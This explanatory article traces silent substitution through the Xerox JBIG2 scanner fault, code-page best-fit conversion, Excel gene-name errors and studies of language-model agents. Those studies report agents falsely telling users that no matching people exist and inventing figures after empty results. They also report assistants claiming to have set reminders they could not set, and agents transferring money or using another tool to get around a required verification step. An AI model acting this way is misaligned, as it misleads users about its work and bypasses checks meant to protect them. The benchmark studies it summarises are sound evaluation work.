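# How systems answer requests they cannot represent: silent substitution and outputs outside the training distribution

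## What happens when a system cannot represent a request

Software accepts a limited range of requests. A web form has certain fields, an image classifier has a fixed list of labels, and a voice assistant has a fixed set of tools. A request is *supported* if the system's vocabulary, labels, tools or training data cover it, and *unsupported* otherwise. Some systems respond to an unsupported request with an error message. Many others answer a similar request that they do support, or make up a missing input, and return the result in the same form as any other. This is *silent substitution*, and it occurs in office equipment as well as in language models. A well-documented case is a fault in Xerox scanners that the computer scientist David Kriesel made public in August 2013.

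### The Xerox scanners

On 24 July 2013, Kriesel and colleagues used a Xerox WorkCentre to scan and print a construction plan that had each room's floor area printed in a box. The copy listed one room at about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it at 14. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* reports that areas were wrong in three places. The WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, while the 7556 produced different wrong numbers from run to run. In a cost table from some weeks earlier, a 65 had become an 85, which was noticed because the figures in such tables usually run in ascending order.

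Text recognition was switched off, so the machines were only storing pictures of pages. Kriesel printed columns of digits in 7-point Arial and scanned them, and many sixes came back as eights, while others beside them came back intact. The false eights had the small dent on the left side that distinguishes an 8 from a 6. Stray pixels could not explain the dent; the machine had put whole patches of the image in the wrong place.

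The errors came from how the scanners compressed pages. They used JBIG2, a black-and-white image format common in PDF files. The encoder cuts the page into small patches, typically one per character, and compares each patch with those it has already stored. If it finds a close enough match, it saves only a reference to the stored patch and a position on the page. Otherwise, it stores the new patch. In the lossy variant, *pattern matching and substitution*, the file holds only these patches, references and positions. In the lossless variant, *soft pattern matching*, the encoder also saves a difference image, which the viewing program uses to restore the original pixels. Kriesel could not inspect Xerox's code, but he inferred that the machines left out this correction. The page stayed sharp because each wrong digit was a clean scan of a real digit from elsewhere on the same page.

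When one of Kriesel's readers raised the quality level on a Xerox ColorQube 9203, altered numbers became much rarer, but some characters became unreadable. In *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines*, Kriesel considered this less harmful, because a user who sees an illegible character scans the page again, while a sharp but incorrect character gives no reason to rescan.

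Xerox's account of the fault changed within a week. In its first statement, on 6 August, the engineer Francis Tse blamed low quality and resolution settings, and pointed to a notice beside the quality setting in the device's web interface that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals". The next day a vice president, Rick Dastin, assured customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* that the factory settings would not produce the error. Kriesel then reported, in *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings*, that a WorkCentre 7545 had altered numbers at the factory compression level and 300 dots per inch, a higher resolution than the default. He knew of no warning attached to that compression level. On 11 August Dastin conceded that a software bug also allowed substitutions at the default and highest-quality settings. Kriesel estimated that the bug was eight years old and,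 from reseller data, that it affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013) lists the repairs, which the company released in waves from 22 August to 10 October.

Xerox and Kriesel never fully agreed about which pages were at risk. In a question-and-answer sheet, Xerox (2013) limited the risk to "stress documents", meaning pages with some combination of small type, poor legibility, stray pixels and repeated scanning. Kriesel maintained that the problem also affected small characters that were perfectly readable. Neither account gives an error rate, so there is no good estimate of how many documents are wrong.

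They also differed over the warning. Dastin defended the smallest-file mode by saying that Xerox had built it deliberately for users short of storage or bandwidth, and had documented the risk in the manuals and on the devices. That is true, but the notice was on a settings page and not in the PDF, so someone who received the file had no reason to look for it. In *Conference call with Xerox*, Kriesel considered only two remedies adequate. Xerox could remove this kind of compression, or it could both require users to dismiss a notice at every scan and watermark the PDF to warn later readers.

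The same post recounts, from memory, that Kriesel suggested to Tse that if he disputed a JBIG2 scan, nobody could prove him wrong, and Tse agreed. German regulators took a similar view. Duff Johnson (2015), in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*, reported that from March 2015 federal agencies could use neither variant of pattern matching for scans with legal weight. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) explained in a later version of the guideline that even when the software works correctly, nobody can reliably establish that the scan matches the original. The lossless variant restores every pixel if the encoder saves a complete difference image, but the guideline governs scans that replace the paper, and nobody can check that the image is complete once the paper is gone.

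### The gap between the request and the answer

The scanner fault has a structure that recurs in very different systems. Let $r$ be a request and $S$ the set of requests that a system supports. The system first interprets $r$ as some member of $S$, written $\pi(r)$, and then computes an answer to that:

$$r \;\longrightarrow\; \pi(r) \in S \;\longrightarrow\; f(\pi(r)).$$

If $r$ belongs to $S$, a sound interpreter gives $\pi(r) = r$. If $r$ is outside $S$, then $\pi(r)$ must differ from $r$, because the interpreter can return only members of $S$. The answer may then be right for $\pi(r)$ but wrong for $r$.

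In the scanner, $r$ is a patch of pixels that shows a 6, $S$ is the collection of patches already stored, $\pi(r)$ is a stored 8, and $f$ draws the stored patch in the right position. The drawing step works correctly, so no test of that step alone would find the fault. Unlike many systems, the encoder could have enlarged $S$ by adding the 6. It failed to do so only because its matching rule treated the 6 and the 8 as the same shape.

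Whether a reader notices the substitution depends on what comes with the answer. Suppose a weather site covers only cities, and a reader who asks for a village's forecast gets the one for a city 60 kilometres away. If the page names the city, the reader sees $\pi(r)$ and can judge whether it is close enough. A line giving the distance to the nearest weather station would also serve as a warning. If the page shows only the village's name above the city's forecast, the output includes neither $\pi(r)$ nor its distance from $r$, and the substitution is silent.

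The system and the user may measure distance differently. A small 6 and a small 8 look almost the same in pixels, but in a cost table, 65 and 85 differ by 20 units of money. A system that accepts only close matches is safe to the extent that its measure of closeness follows the one that matters to the user, and the scanner's did not. A difference image records exactly what separates $r$ from $\pi(r)$, so leaving it out makes the file smaller but also discards that evidence.

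The mathematics also explains why Tse had to agree with Kriesel about proof. If two requests $r_1$ and $r_2$ have the same interpretation, $\pi(r_1) = \pi(r_2)$, they get the same answer, so nobody who has only the answer can tell which request was made. An 8 on the scan could have been an 8 or a 6 on the paper. People found the 2013 errors by using knowledge from outside the digits, namely that a larger room should have a larger area and that the prices should ascend. No such check exists for a page of unrelated measurements.

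Substitution can also occur when the request itself is fine but part of its input is missing. The system may invent the missing material and answer as if the user had supplied it. This is harmless when a booking program receives no travel date and assumes today's without saying so, but dangerous when a model describes an X-ray that nobody attached. A system can also discard input it did receive, as when a web interface drops a search condition it does not recognise and answers the broader query. In each case the result looks complete, though the system answered something other than what the user sent.

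### Other ways to get a wrong answer, or none

An ordinary mistake is a wrong answer to a supported request. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs may call a cat a dog. The right label was on its list and it interpreted the task correctly, but the computation $f$ went wrong. More training or better code can fix this error, but neither will enable the program to label an airplane correctly while its list contains only cats and dogs.

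An *honest error* is a response that says the request was not understood or is not supported. It may be unhelpful or even mistaken, as when a program rejects a date because it does not recognize the format, but the user still knows that the question is open. A policy refusal also withholds the answer, but in that case the system can represent the request and could carry it out if a rule did not forbid it. For example, a bank's assistant that will not disclose another customer's balance can already represent the request, so extending its vocabulary would not change the response.

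Deliberate deception requires information that the answer is false and an aim to make the reader believe it, but silent substitution requires neither. Once the encoder has matched a 6 to a stored 8, the file contains no trace of the 6, so the machine has nothing to conceal. Dastin acknowledged that Xerox knew substitution could happen at the highest compression, while the support staff Kriesel dealt with were amazed to see it. What the company knew affects its duty to warn customers, but it doesn't change how the digits were altered. Distinguishing substitution from deception matters because a reader cannot tell them apart from the output, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

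### Terms for trained models

In the scanner, $S$ is a list that an engineer could in principle print. The limits of a system that learns from examples are harder to state, and researchers have their own terms for them. A *classifier* is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. The *training distribution* is the statistical source of the examples it learned from, such as daylight photographs that owners took of their pets. A new photograph of that kind is *in-distribution*. An input from any other source is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an airplane image given to a classifier of cats and dogs.

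Two kinds of departure from the training distribution matter most here. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change in appearance or frequency but the correct labels still apply, so a cartoon of a cat should still be labeled "cat". *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines this formally as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the distribution of labels given an input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Under *semantic shift*, the inputs belong to classes that the model has no label for, as the airplane does. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input such as a cartoon airplane can show both.

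A system can answer correctly in unfamiliar conditions only if it can represent the right answer. A driving system may perform worse at night than by day, but it still has the categories it needs. If it has no category for bicycles, any label it gives a bicycle is a substitute. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that the model should make no prediction in such cases.

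Researchers further divide semantic shift by how much the new inputs resemble the training data. For the pet classifier, a fox would be *near OOD* and an airplane *far OOD*. The boundary between them is a matter of judgement. The fox is usually harder to detect as OOD.

A typical classifier does not produce a label directly. It computes one raw score for each of its $K$ labels, the *logits* $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the *softmax* function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one:

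$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

With logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", softmax gives probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. Logits of −3 and −6 give the same probabilities, because only the gap between the logits matters; a constant added to every logit cancels out of the fraction. Softmax divides all of the probability among the listed labels and leaves none for "neither". So an airplane that happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs can receive a confident label, as Li and colleagues point out.

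An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. Similar items have embeddings that are close together, so "car" is near "automobile" and far from "banana". Search systems use embeddings to find the stored item closest to a query, and some item is always closest, even if it is far from the query.

*Confidence* is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. For a classifier, this is usually the largest softmax value, such as the 0.95 above. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a weather service forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, the service is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is measured over many forecasts under particular conditions, and good calibration under those conditions does not guarantee good calibration on new kinds of input.

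*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that the question cannot be answered as put. A pet classifier might abstain by sending a photograph to a human whenever its confidence is below 0.9. It would still label the airplane, because its confidence there was 0.95. It would also send a human a blurred cat that it had labelled correctly at 0.8. This is a *false abstention*, in which the system declines a request that it could have answered correctly.

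## Data formats and web interfaces that replace what they cannot represent

### Characters that a code page lacks

Computers store text as numbers, and an *encoding* assigns a number to each character. Unicode, which most current software uses, covers nearly every writing system. Many older Windows programs instead use *code pages*, most of which hold only 256 characters. Code page 1252 covers English, French, German and other languages in the Latin alphabet, and code page 1253 covers Greek. When one of these programs receives Unicode text, Windows converts it to the program's code page, but some characters have no counterpart there.

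Microsoft's *How to use character encoding classes in .NET* describes three ways to handle a character that the target encoding lacks. *Best-fit fallback* substitutes a similar character and is the default for code pages. *Replacement fallback* writes a fixed marker, such as a question mark. *Exception fallback* stops the conversion and reports which character failed and where. In one example, converting a circled S, a superscript 5 and an infinity sign to code page 1252 with best-fit fallback produces "? 5 8". The circled S has no similar character in the code page, so it becomes a question mark. The superscript 5 becomes an ordinary 5, which would turn 10⁵ into 105. The infinity sign becomes an 8, and as with the Xerox scanners, readers can't tell the substituted digit from an original one.

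Programs can avoid this substitution. Microsoft's *WideCharToMultiByte function (stringapiset.h)*, the reference page for the Windows function that does the conversion, recommends using a setting that turns off best fit when converting strings such as file names and user names. With this setting, the function writes a default character in place of any character that would not survive conversion to the code page and back. In the notation of the previous section, it compares $\pi(r)$ with $r$ while both are still available. The function runs faster without such checks, and some older programs rely on best fit.

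Best fit also creates security faults, because a conversion can introduce a character with a special meaning after a program has checked that a file name contains none. *WorstFit* (Tsai and Splitline, 2025) showed that this affected many well-known applications. The faults included argument injection, in which a program treats part of a file name as an instruction, and path traversal, in which a file name leads outside the intended folder. Some let an attacker run code on the machine.

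XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools, had this fault. Its maintainers fixed it by making the tools use UTF-8, a Unicode encoding, so that far fewer characters need a substitute. The fix works only on Windows 10 version 1903 and later.

Where a substitute is unavoidable, Unicode provides a *replacement character*, U+FFFD, which many fonts draw as a question mark in a black diamond. It is clearer than an ordinary question mark, which might have been in the original text. But it shows only that something is missing, not what it was. According to XZ Utils, Windows allows file names that contain invalid sequences, and conversion to UTF-8 replaces each invalid sequence with U+FFFD, so two different names can become identical.

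### Gene names that become dates

The name of the human gene SEPT2 looks like a date, so Excel changes it to 2 September when a biologist types it, pastes it in a list or opens a text file that contains it. Because Excel stores dates as the number of days since the start of 1900, changing the cell's format back to text produces a five-digit number and does not restore the gene's name.

Excel can store "SEPT2" as text, whereas code page 1252 cannot store an infinity sign at all. But Excel has no data type for gene symbols, so unless the user has already marked the column as text, it picks a type based on the spelling. The type it picks seems to depend on the computer's language. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found the gene AGO2 turned into August, probably by a spreadsheet set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and TAMM41 into January, which is *tammikuu*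 in Finnish.

The largest available survey screened 166,139 open-access genomics articles from 2014 to 2020 and found 11,117 with gene lists in Excel files. Manual checks of every suspect file confirmed errors in 3,436 of these articles, or 30.9 per cent. An earlier survey, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, had found errors in 704 of 3,597 papers from 18 journals, or 19.6 per cent. The higher rate does not show that the problem grew, because the later survey covered more journals and also counted gene names converted to five-digit numbers. Within the later survey, the rate stayed between 28 and 33 per cent every year, despite the publicity the earlier one received in 2016. The newest count, from *Gene Updater*, a paper about a correction tool, covers only 81 files with gene symbols from June 2022, of which 28 had date errors.

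These surveys counted damaged files, which do not necessarily make a paper's conclusions wrong. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the errors matter little to the conclusions, but they see them as a symptom of a larger problem, which is that spreadsheets silently introduce errors into files too long to read through.

The damage is sometimes permanent. *Gene Updater* could correct 78.6 per cent of the damaged files. The rest contained "Mar-01" or "Mar-02" without a gene description, and since MARC1 and MARCH1 turn into the same date, nothing in the file showed which gene the researchers had meant.

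The committee that names human genes changed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1 before Microsoft changed Excel. Fifadra then announced, in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, that all users could switch off the automatic conversions. MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023) dates the announcement to October 2023. The setting protects people who know about it. In tests by Abeysooriya and colleagues, two free spreadsheet programs, LibreOffice and Gnumeric, did not convert gene names.

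### Lenient and strict handling of input

Engineers have long disagreed about what software should do with input it does not expect. A *strict* program rejects such input, and a *lenient* program accepts it and tries to interpret it. The usual argument for leniency is the *robustness principle*: "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413; Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) traces the principle to the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, where it follows an acknowledgment that people might interpret the specification differently. A 1996 version also included the advice to "discard faulty input silently, without returning an error message" when in doubt, unless the specification required one.

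A *silent drop* occurs when a search service accepts a condition in a query, ignores it and runs the rest of the query without reporting the omission. The sender gets a normal reply, but to a broader query than the one they sent. By contrast, if a receiver discards a whole network message, the sender gets no reply and may try again.

Leniency has advantages. It let people connect early Internet software before the specifications were finished, and Thomson and Schinazi agree that a working protocol is far more useful than a perfect document. Flexible formats also help non-experts, such as people who write web pages by hand. Some devices can never be updated, so systems that communicate with them have to tolerate their faults. Even a strict system may sometimes need to stay silent, because an attacker could exploit a server that answers every bad message from a stranger with an error.

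Thomson and Schinazi accept software that survives bugs and attacks, but they object to tolerating unexpected input as a permanent policy, because the faults accumulate. If a program with a bug works well enough that nobody fixes it, other programs have to accommodate the bug, and it eventually becomes a de facto part of the protocol. In their example, some widely used servers for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, closed the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension field. Client developers had to avoid sending such messages, even though the specification allowed them.

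A faulty new program fails immediately if most existing programs are strict, so its developer has to repair it. If most are lenient, the program works, and later programs must tolerate its faults too. Strictness also shuts out people who cannot or will not change their software. Thomson and Schinazi accept that this can split a protocol's users into groups whose software no longer works together, and they limit their advice to software that people can update. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the document, gave it "broad but not unanimous approval" because some engineers doubted that the advice applied in every situation.

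The dispute is partly about whether the tolerance is documented. Routers exchange information about available routes using a protocol called BGP. Its specification required a router to reset the whole connection after an invalid update, but many networks instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted this more tolerant practice and set precise rules for each kind of error, so engineers could predict how routers would respond. Users of commercial search services often have no such rules to consult.

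### A test for ignored conditions

Many commercial databases have an *API*, an interface through which other programs can query them. Each address that accepts queries is an *endpoint*, and each query sets *parameters* such as a job title or a company size. A machine-readable *schema* lists the parameters and sometimes the values they accept. Increasingly, the program sending the queries is an *agent*, a language model that uses such services to carry out a person's request. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) measured what these services do with values they do not recognise.

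One people-search service uses the code `vp` for vice presidents and writes a range of 51 to 200 employees as `51,200`. A call with both values in the right form returned 28,417 people. A call with `vice_president` in place of `vp` returned none. A call with the range written as `51-200` returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as a call that left the range out. All four calls returned a success code. The empty result might make a careful user suspicious, but nothing in the list of 160,884 signals an error, although most of the people on it work at companies of the wrong size.

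The test generalises this comparison. For each parameter, the program makes three kinds of call that are otherwise identical:

- $C$ leaves the parameter out;
- $A$ gives it a valid value;
- $B$ gives it an altered value of the sort a language model might plausibly produce, such as a synonym, a plural or a different separator.

The program reduces each reply to a signature, $\mathrm{sig}$, made up of the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five. It then checks for the following outcomes in order.

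| Outcome | What the calls show | What happened to the altered value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The service, or a checking layer in front of it, rejects $B$ | The caller learns that it was invalid |
| Normalised | $\mathrm{sig}(B) = \mathrm{sig}(A)$ | The service read it correctly |
| Silent empty | $B$ returns nothing, though $A$ returns results | It matched no records |
| Silent drop | $\mathrm{sig}(B) = \mathrm{sig}(C)$ | The service ignored it |
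| Silent coercion | None of the above | The service read it as something else |

In the example, the company-size range is a silent drop because $B$ and $C$ both return 160,884 people while $A$ returns 28,417. No single reply would have revealed this. Li and colleagues credit the underlying method to earlier work on software testing. They extend it by generating the altered values automatically from the schema and a short list of synonyms, and by choosing values that a language model might send.

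Results from a live database can change between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042, so the program makes call $C$ twice to measure the normal variation. It discards a parameter if the service rejects the supposedly valid value. It also discards a parameter if $A$ and $C$ match, because if a valid value doesn't change the results, the program can't tell whether the service ignored an invalid one. This last rule removed 42 of the 135 parameters tested. The service may always ignore some of these parameters, in which case the study undercounts silent drops.

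### Which services report the error

Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public API descriptions containing 721,320 parameters. Only 7.5 per cent of the parameters had a machine-readable list of legal values, and 15.2 per cent had any constraint that software could check, such as a list, a format or a numerical range. In 40.1 per cent of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in prose.

A missing constraint is not always a defect, because some parameters, such as a person's name, can have no complete list of legal values. The problem in the people-search example, a fixed vocabulary that appears only in prose, affected just 0.3 per cent of the public parameters and 2.4 per cent of those available through Monid, a commercial gateway that gives customers access to many vendors' services through one account. The paper suggests that many public schemas come straight from program code,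 which already contains the list, while people write the descriptions meant for agents by hand.

They then sent altered values to services from 27 vendors through Monid and scored 219 of the results. Excluding values that the services read correctly, all 111 calls that broke a machine-checkable rule returned an explicit error. Of the 61 calls that broke a rule stated only in prose, 44 failed silently.

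The perfect score mainly reflects Monid, which checks every call against the schema before passing it on. That check produced 110 of the 111 errors, so the vendors never received those calls, and it is unknown how they would have handled the same values sent directly. The 44 silent failures do come from the vendors, since those calls had passed Monid's check. Monid's error messages named the faulty parameter and listed the legal values, while all 14 vendor rejections returned only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

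The proportion of 44 in 61 is not an estimate for web services in general, because the sample includes only services on Monid that let the caller read data, cost no more than two US cents a call and accepted a valid query the authors constructed. The vendor rows in the paper's appendix add up to a different total, 64 silent failures in 82 calls, perhaps because they include calls that the authors excluded elsewhere. The rate for this sample is above 70 per cent by either count.

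The authors disclose that they are affiliated with the company that runs Monid. They attribute almost every honest error to the gateway's check, which is an argument for using such a gateway, although they argue that the findings reflect badly on the vendors and do not flatter the gateway. In their favour, they released the data and an identifier for every call, so others can retrieve the original results. The audit of public documents does not depend on Monid.

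### What the agents told their users

In the next experiment, twelve language models from eight families received ordinary requests, such as finding engineers at US companies, and had to fill in three parameters of one people-search service. None of the parameters had a machine-readable list of accepted values, but their descriptions differed in how many of those values they listed. The description of `department` gave only one of its eighteen accepted values, "executive". All 88 calls that tested `department` used a value the service did not accept, and all returned no results. For the two parameters whose descriptions listed every value, only 9 of 178 calls failed. For example, when a request asked for people with "verified" email addresses, the models chose the correct value, `valid`, in all 23 calls.

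The models could therefore use an unfamiliar vocabulary once they had seen it. Li and colleagues then moved the list of legal values into the schema and changed nothing else. Failures on `department` fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The list shows the model which values to choose from and allows a checking layer to reject anything else. The check is rarely needed, because only 3 of 395 calls with such lists contained an unlisted value.

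An empty result is harmless if the agent reports it with suitable caution, so the study also included complete conversations, in which each model received the real reply and could try again. Of 192 conversations, 94 ended with an empty result. The models tried a different value in only 11 of these, and no retry succeeded. In one conversation, a model looking for information security staff tried `information_security`, `security` and `cybersecurity`, but the service files them under `it`. In another, the model removed the department filter and received 42,619,384 records from every department.

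In 41 per cent of the 94 conversations, the agent ended by telling the user that no such people existed, and in 28 per cent it did so without qualification. In one conversation, it said flatly that nobody works in engineering at US companies. In another 12 per cent of conversations, the agent invented a number, such as five to seven million engineers. One model produced eight of these invented numbers. Most answers included a caveat, such as that the database might be incomplete. A caveat is better than a false statement, but the user knows even less than the agent about which terms the service accepts.

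Another language model sorted the answers into these categories. Its instructions stated that a vocabulary mismatch had caused the empty result, which may have made it more likely to classify answers as faulty. In comparison conversations where the service returned real data, the agents did not claim that nothing existed, so the empty results prompted the false denials.

The paper suggests that people who build agents have them repeat a query without its condition whenever the query returns nothing. If the broader query returns millions of records, the condition is suspect. The agent must not then present the broader result as an answer to the original question, because that would silently drop the condition.

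### When "certified pre-owned" became "used"

The authors repeated the experiment with two more vendors, and none of the 355 calls returned an empty result for lack of the right term. One service didn't document any values for its language parameter and returned nothing for full names such as "English". Every model still sent `en`, `es` or `fr`, because these codes belong to a widely known international standard.

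The other service sold cars. Its documentation described one parameter as "Vehicle condition: used or new," but the service also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned, meaning a used car that a manufacturer or dealer has inspected and certified. When asked for certified pre-owned cars near a given postcode, the models sent `used` in all 23 calls. The service returned 21 plausible cars and no error, but the authors judged the cars to be wrong.

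They call this a *semantic downgrade*, in which the caller weakens its own request to the nearest one the documented vocabulary can express. The description of `department` gave one example, and the models invented further values. The description of vehicle condition read like a complete list, so the models used only the values in it. Keeping to the list prevented empty results, but the user received an answer to a different question.

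The three-call test cannot detect this substitution because the model replaced $r$, "certified pre-owned", with $\pi(r)$, `used`, before it contacted the service. The test checks whether a service mishandles an altered value, but this service received a valid one. If the test compares the model's call with one that omits the condition, the model's call returns results that are not empty and differ from the unrestricted list, as they should when a valid condition works. Finding the error requires the original request, which the service never receives.

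The same fix worked here. When the schema listed every condition, including `cpo`, downgrades fell from 23 of 179 calls to 0 of 176.

That solution depends on the service having a term for what the user wants. The authors found the accepted `department` values by trial and error, and those they list include `it`, `product` and `research` but nothing for engineering. Unless the list is incomplete, a model asked to find engineers has to choose a different department or omit the condition. With 0 failures in 89, the calls stopped coming back empty, but the people they returned may not have been engineers.

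## Assistants asked for something their tools cannot do

### From the user's words to the reply

On its own, a language model can only write text. To look something up or carry out an action, it needs *tools*, which are functions in other programs. The developer gives the model each tool's name, purpose and parameters. When a request arrives, the model writes either an ordinary reply or a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a tool and gives a value for each parameter. The assistant's software runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, then the model replies to the user.

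*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only available tool checks for sales on the Nintendo Switch, and its parameters are a game title and a region. The assistant should reply that it can't check PlayStation prices, but because the request includes a title and a region, the model may call the tool anyway. The call omits "PlayStation" because the tool has no parameter for it, and the tool returns a correct result for the Switch. If the model then writes "No, it isn't on sale", the user has no reason to suspect that the answer is about a different store.

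As with the certified pre-owned cars, the service never receives the original request. But unlike the Xerox scanner, the assistant still has the user's question and the tool's name in the conversation when it writes its reply, so it could point out the difference.

The researchers tested five small open models on 5,050 cases in which no tool could meet the request, but every detail in the request fitted a parameter and every parameter received a value. The models called the tool in 10.5 to 41.9 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. When the researchers instead paired requests with tools at random, the models called the tool in at most 0.16 per cent of cases. Adding up to four more details to the fitted requests, each with a matching parameter, raised the rate to as much as 90.4 per cent.

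The fit between a request and a tool's parameters seems to cause the wrong calls. When the researchers replaced one parameter with another that had no matching detail in the request, such as whether to include downloadable content, wrong calls fell by 58 per cent in one model and 83 per cent in another. The researchers recorded only whether the model began a call, so the results don't show how many users would have received a misleading reply. They ran three of the five models with reasoning mode switched off.

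Instructing the models to decline when no tool was suitable helped some of them. It reduced wrong calls from 30.4 to 19.9 per cent in Qwen3-8B but made almost no difference in another model. A more effective method changed the models' *attention weights*, which control how strongly one part of a text influences another. The researchers strengthened the weights involved in comparing the tool's purpose with the request and weakened those involved in matching details to parameters. This reduced wrong calls in Qwen3-8B to 4.3 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary single-tool tasks fell from 71 to 67 per cent. The method requires access to a model's internals.

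### Tests in which no tool fits

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) has become a standard set of tests for tool use. In its irrelevance category, none of the available tools suits the request, and the model passes if it makes no call. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models passed 80.2 per cent of these cases on average, and that error rates among open-source models reached 37.5 per cent.

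These scores are hard to interpret, because a model that never used a tool would pass every case, and so would one that made up an answer. The tools are also often unrelated to the request, which makes the mismatch easy to spot. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) is a harder test. In one example, an assistant with access to a database of student records is asked about grades. The model has to choose between calling the tool, asking for more information, saying it cannot answer, and answering directly. Every question needs live data, a database or some other tool, so a direct answer is always made up.

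The models tested in When2Call date from 2024, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, chose correctly 64.3 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored slightly lower but passed 83.8 per cent of the Berkeley irrelevance cases, compared with 35.6 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. Avoiding an unsuitable tool is therefore a different skill from choosing the right alternative. Some models favoured a tool call even when they had no tools, as Llama 3.1 8B did for 67 per cent of the questions.

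Ross and colleagues also trained two small models to decline. Adding examples of correct behaviour to the training data made the smaller model too cautious, and its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 57.9 to 51.7 per cent. Training on pairs of right and wrong responses worked better. The larger model called non-existent tools in 1.2 per cent of cases instead of 19 per cent, and its accuracy on ordinary calls stayed about the same.

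A test can detect whether a model attempts impossible tasks or refuses possible ones by giving it two versions of the same task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In its "insufficient tools" category, the agent has everything it needs for one version but lacks a necessary tool for the other. It scores only if it carries out the first and declines the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

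This was the easiest of the eight categories, with an average score of 67 per cent, compared with 28 per cent when the difficulty was conflicting evidence. Scores ranged from 38.0 per cent for GPT-4o to 96.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best of these models usually recognise that a tool is missing. Opus 4.7 scored 80.0 per cent and lost points only by failing the possible versions of tasks. It declined the impossible version of every task whose possible version it had completed. Each category contains only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted them once, so differences of a few points mean little.

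Some of the remaining failures occurred in multi-step tasks where the agent had the tool for the main action but not for a check that should have come first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing but transferred $500 anyway. In another task, Opus 4.7 used a different tool to get around a required check. In both cases the agent substituted a similar procedure for the one it could not complete.

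### A database without the right column

Many assistants answer questions about an organisation's data by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Suppose a shop keeps a table called `orders` with the columns `order_id`, `customer_id`, `order_date` and `ship_date`. A manager asks how many orders arrived in March 2026. The shop does not record arrival dates, so the assistant should say that it can't answer. But `ship_date` is also a date that belongs to an order, and the model may use it instead:

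```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM orders
WHERE ship_date >= '2026-03-01'
  AND ship_date <  '2026-04-01';
```

The query returns 412, and the assistant replies that 412 orders arrived in March. Suppose 60 of those orders left the warehouse in late March and arrived in April, while 35 orders that left in late February arrived in March. The correct number is 412 − 60 + 35 = 387. Nobody could discover this from the database, because it contains no arrival dates.

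The database checks that `ship_date` exists and that the comparison is valid. It cannot check that the manager meant shipping when she wrote "arrived". If the model had invented a column called `arrival_date`, the database would have rejected the query, so a made-up name is safer here than a real one with the wrong meaning. But if the assistant can read the error message and try again, it may look up the columns that do exist, find `ship_date` and produce the query above. The manager then still receives a silent substitution, even though the database reported the error.

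Running the query again would not help, since it would return 412 every time. The manager could notice the column name only if she saw the query itself. The assistant could instead reply that 412 orders were *shipped* in March and that the shop does not record when they arrived. This reply needs no extra data and lets her decide whether the shipping figure is close enough.

A test of this ability needs questions that the database cannot answer as well as questions that it can, because otherwise a model that always writes a query is never penalized for it. The test could ask the same question about two copies of the table, one with an `arrival_date` column and one without. As in *AgentAbstain*, the model should pass only if it answers when the column is present and declines when it is missing.

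### When the assistant has no tools at all

When an assistant has no tools, any substitution happens in its reply rather than in a tool call. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined such replies in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through a free, text-only website. The assistant could not open web pages, run code, produce images or remember earlier conversations.

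The researchers used language models to search 11,429 English conversations involving the programming language Python, then checked 754 candidates by hand. In 450 of them, the user's request assumed an ability the assistant lacked, most often web access (221 conversations). The assistants responded in five ways, sometimes several in a single conversation.

| Response | What the user wanted | What the assistant did |
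|---|---|---|
| Refusing | The contents of a web page | Replied that it could not browse the internet |
| Qualifying | A program to extract data from a particular website | Wrote one with guessed names for parts of the page, and noted that they depended on the site |
| Steering to another task | The value of 56⁷⁹ × 9206 | Wrote a Python program that would calculate it |
| Fabricating compliance | A reminder to phone someone in two days | Confirmed that it had set the reminder |
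| Attempting without mentioning limits | The effective temperature of the Earth | Worked through the calculation and gave about 0.6 kelvin, where the usual answer is about 255 |

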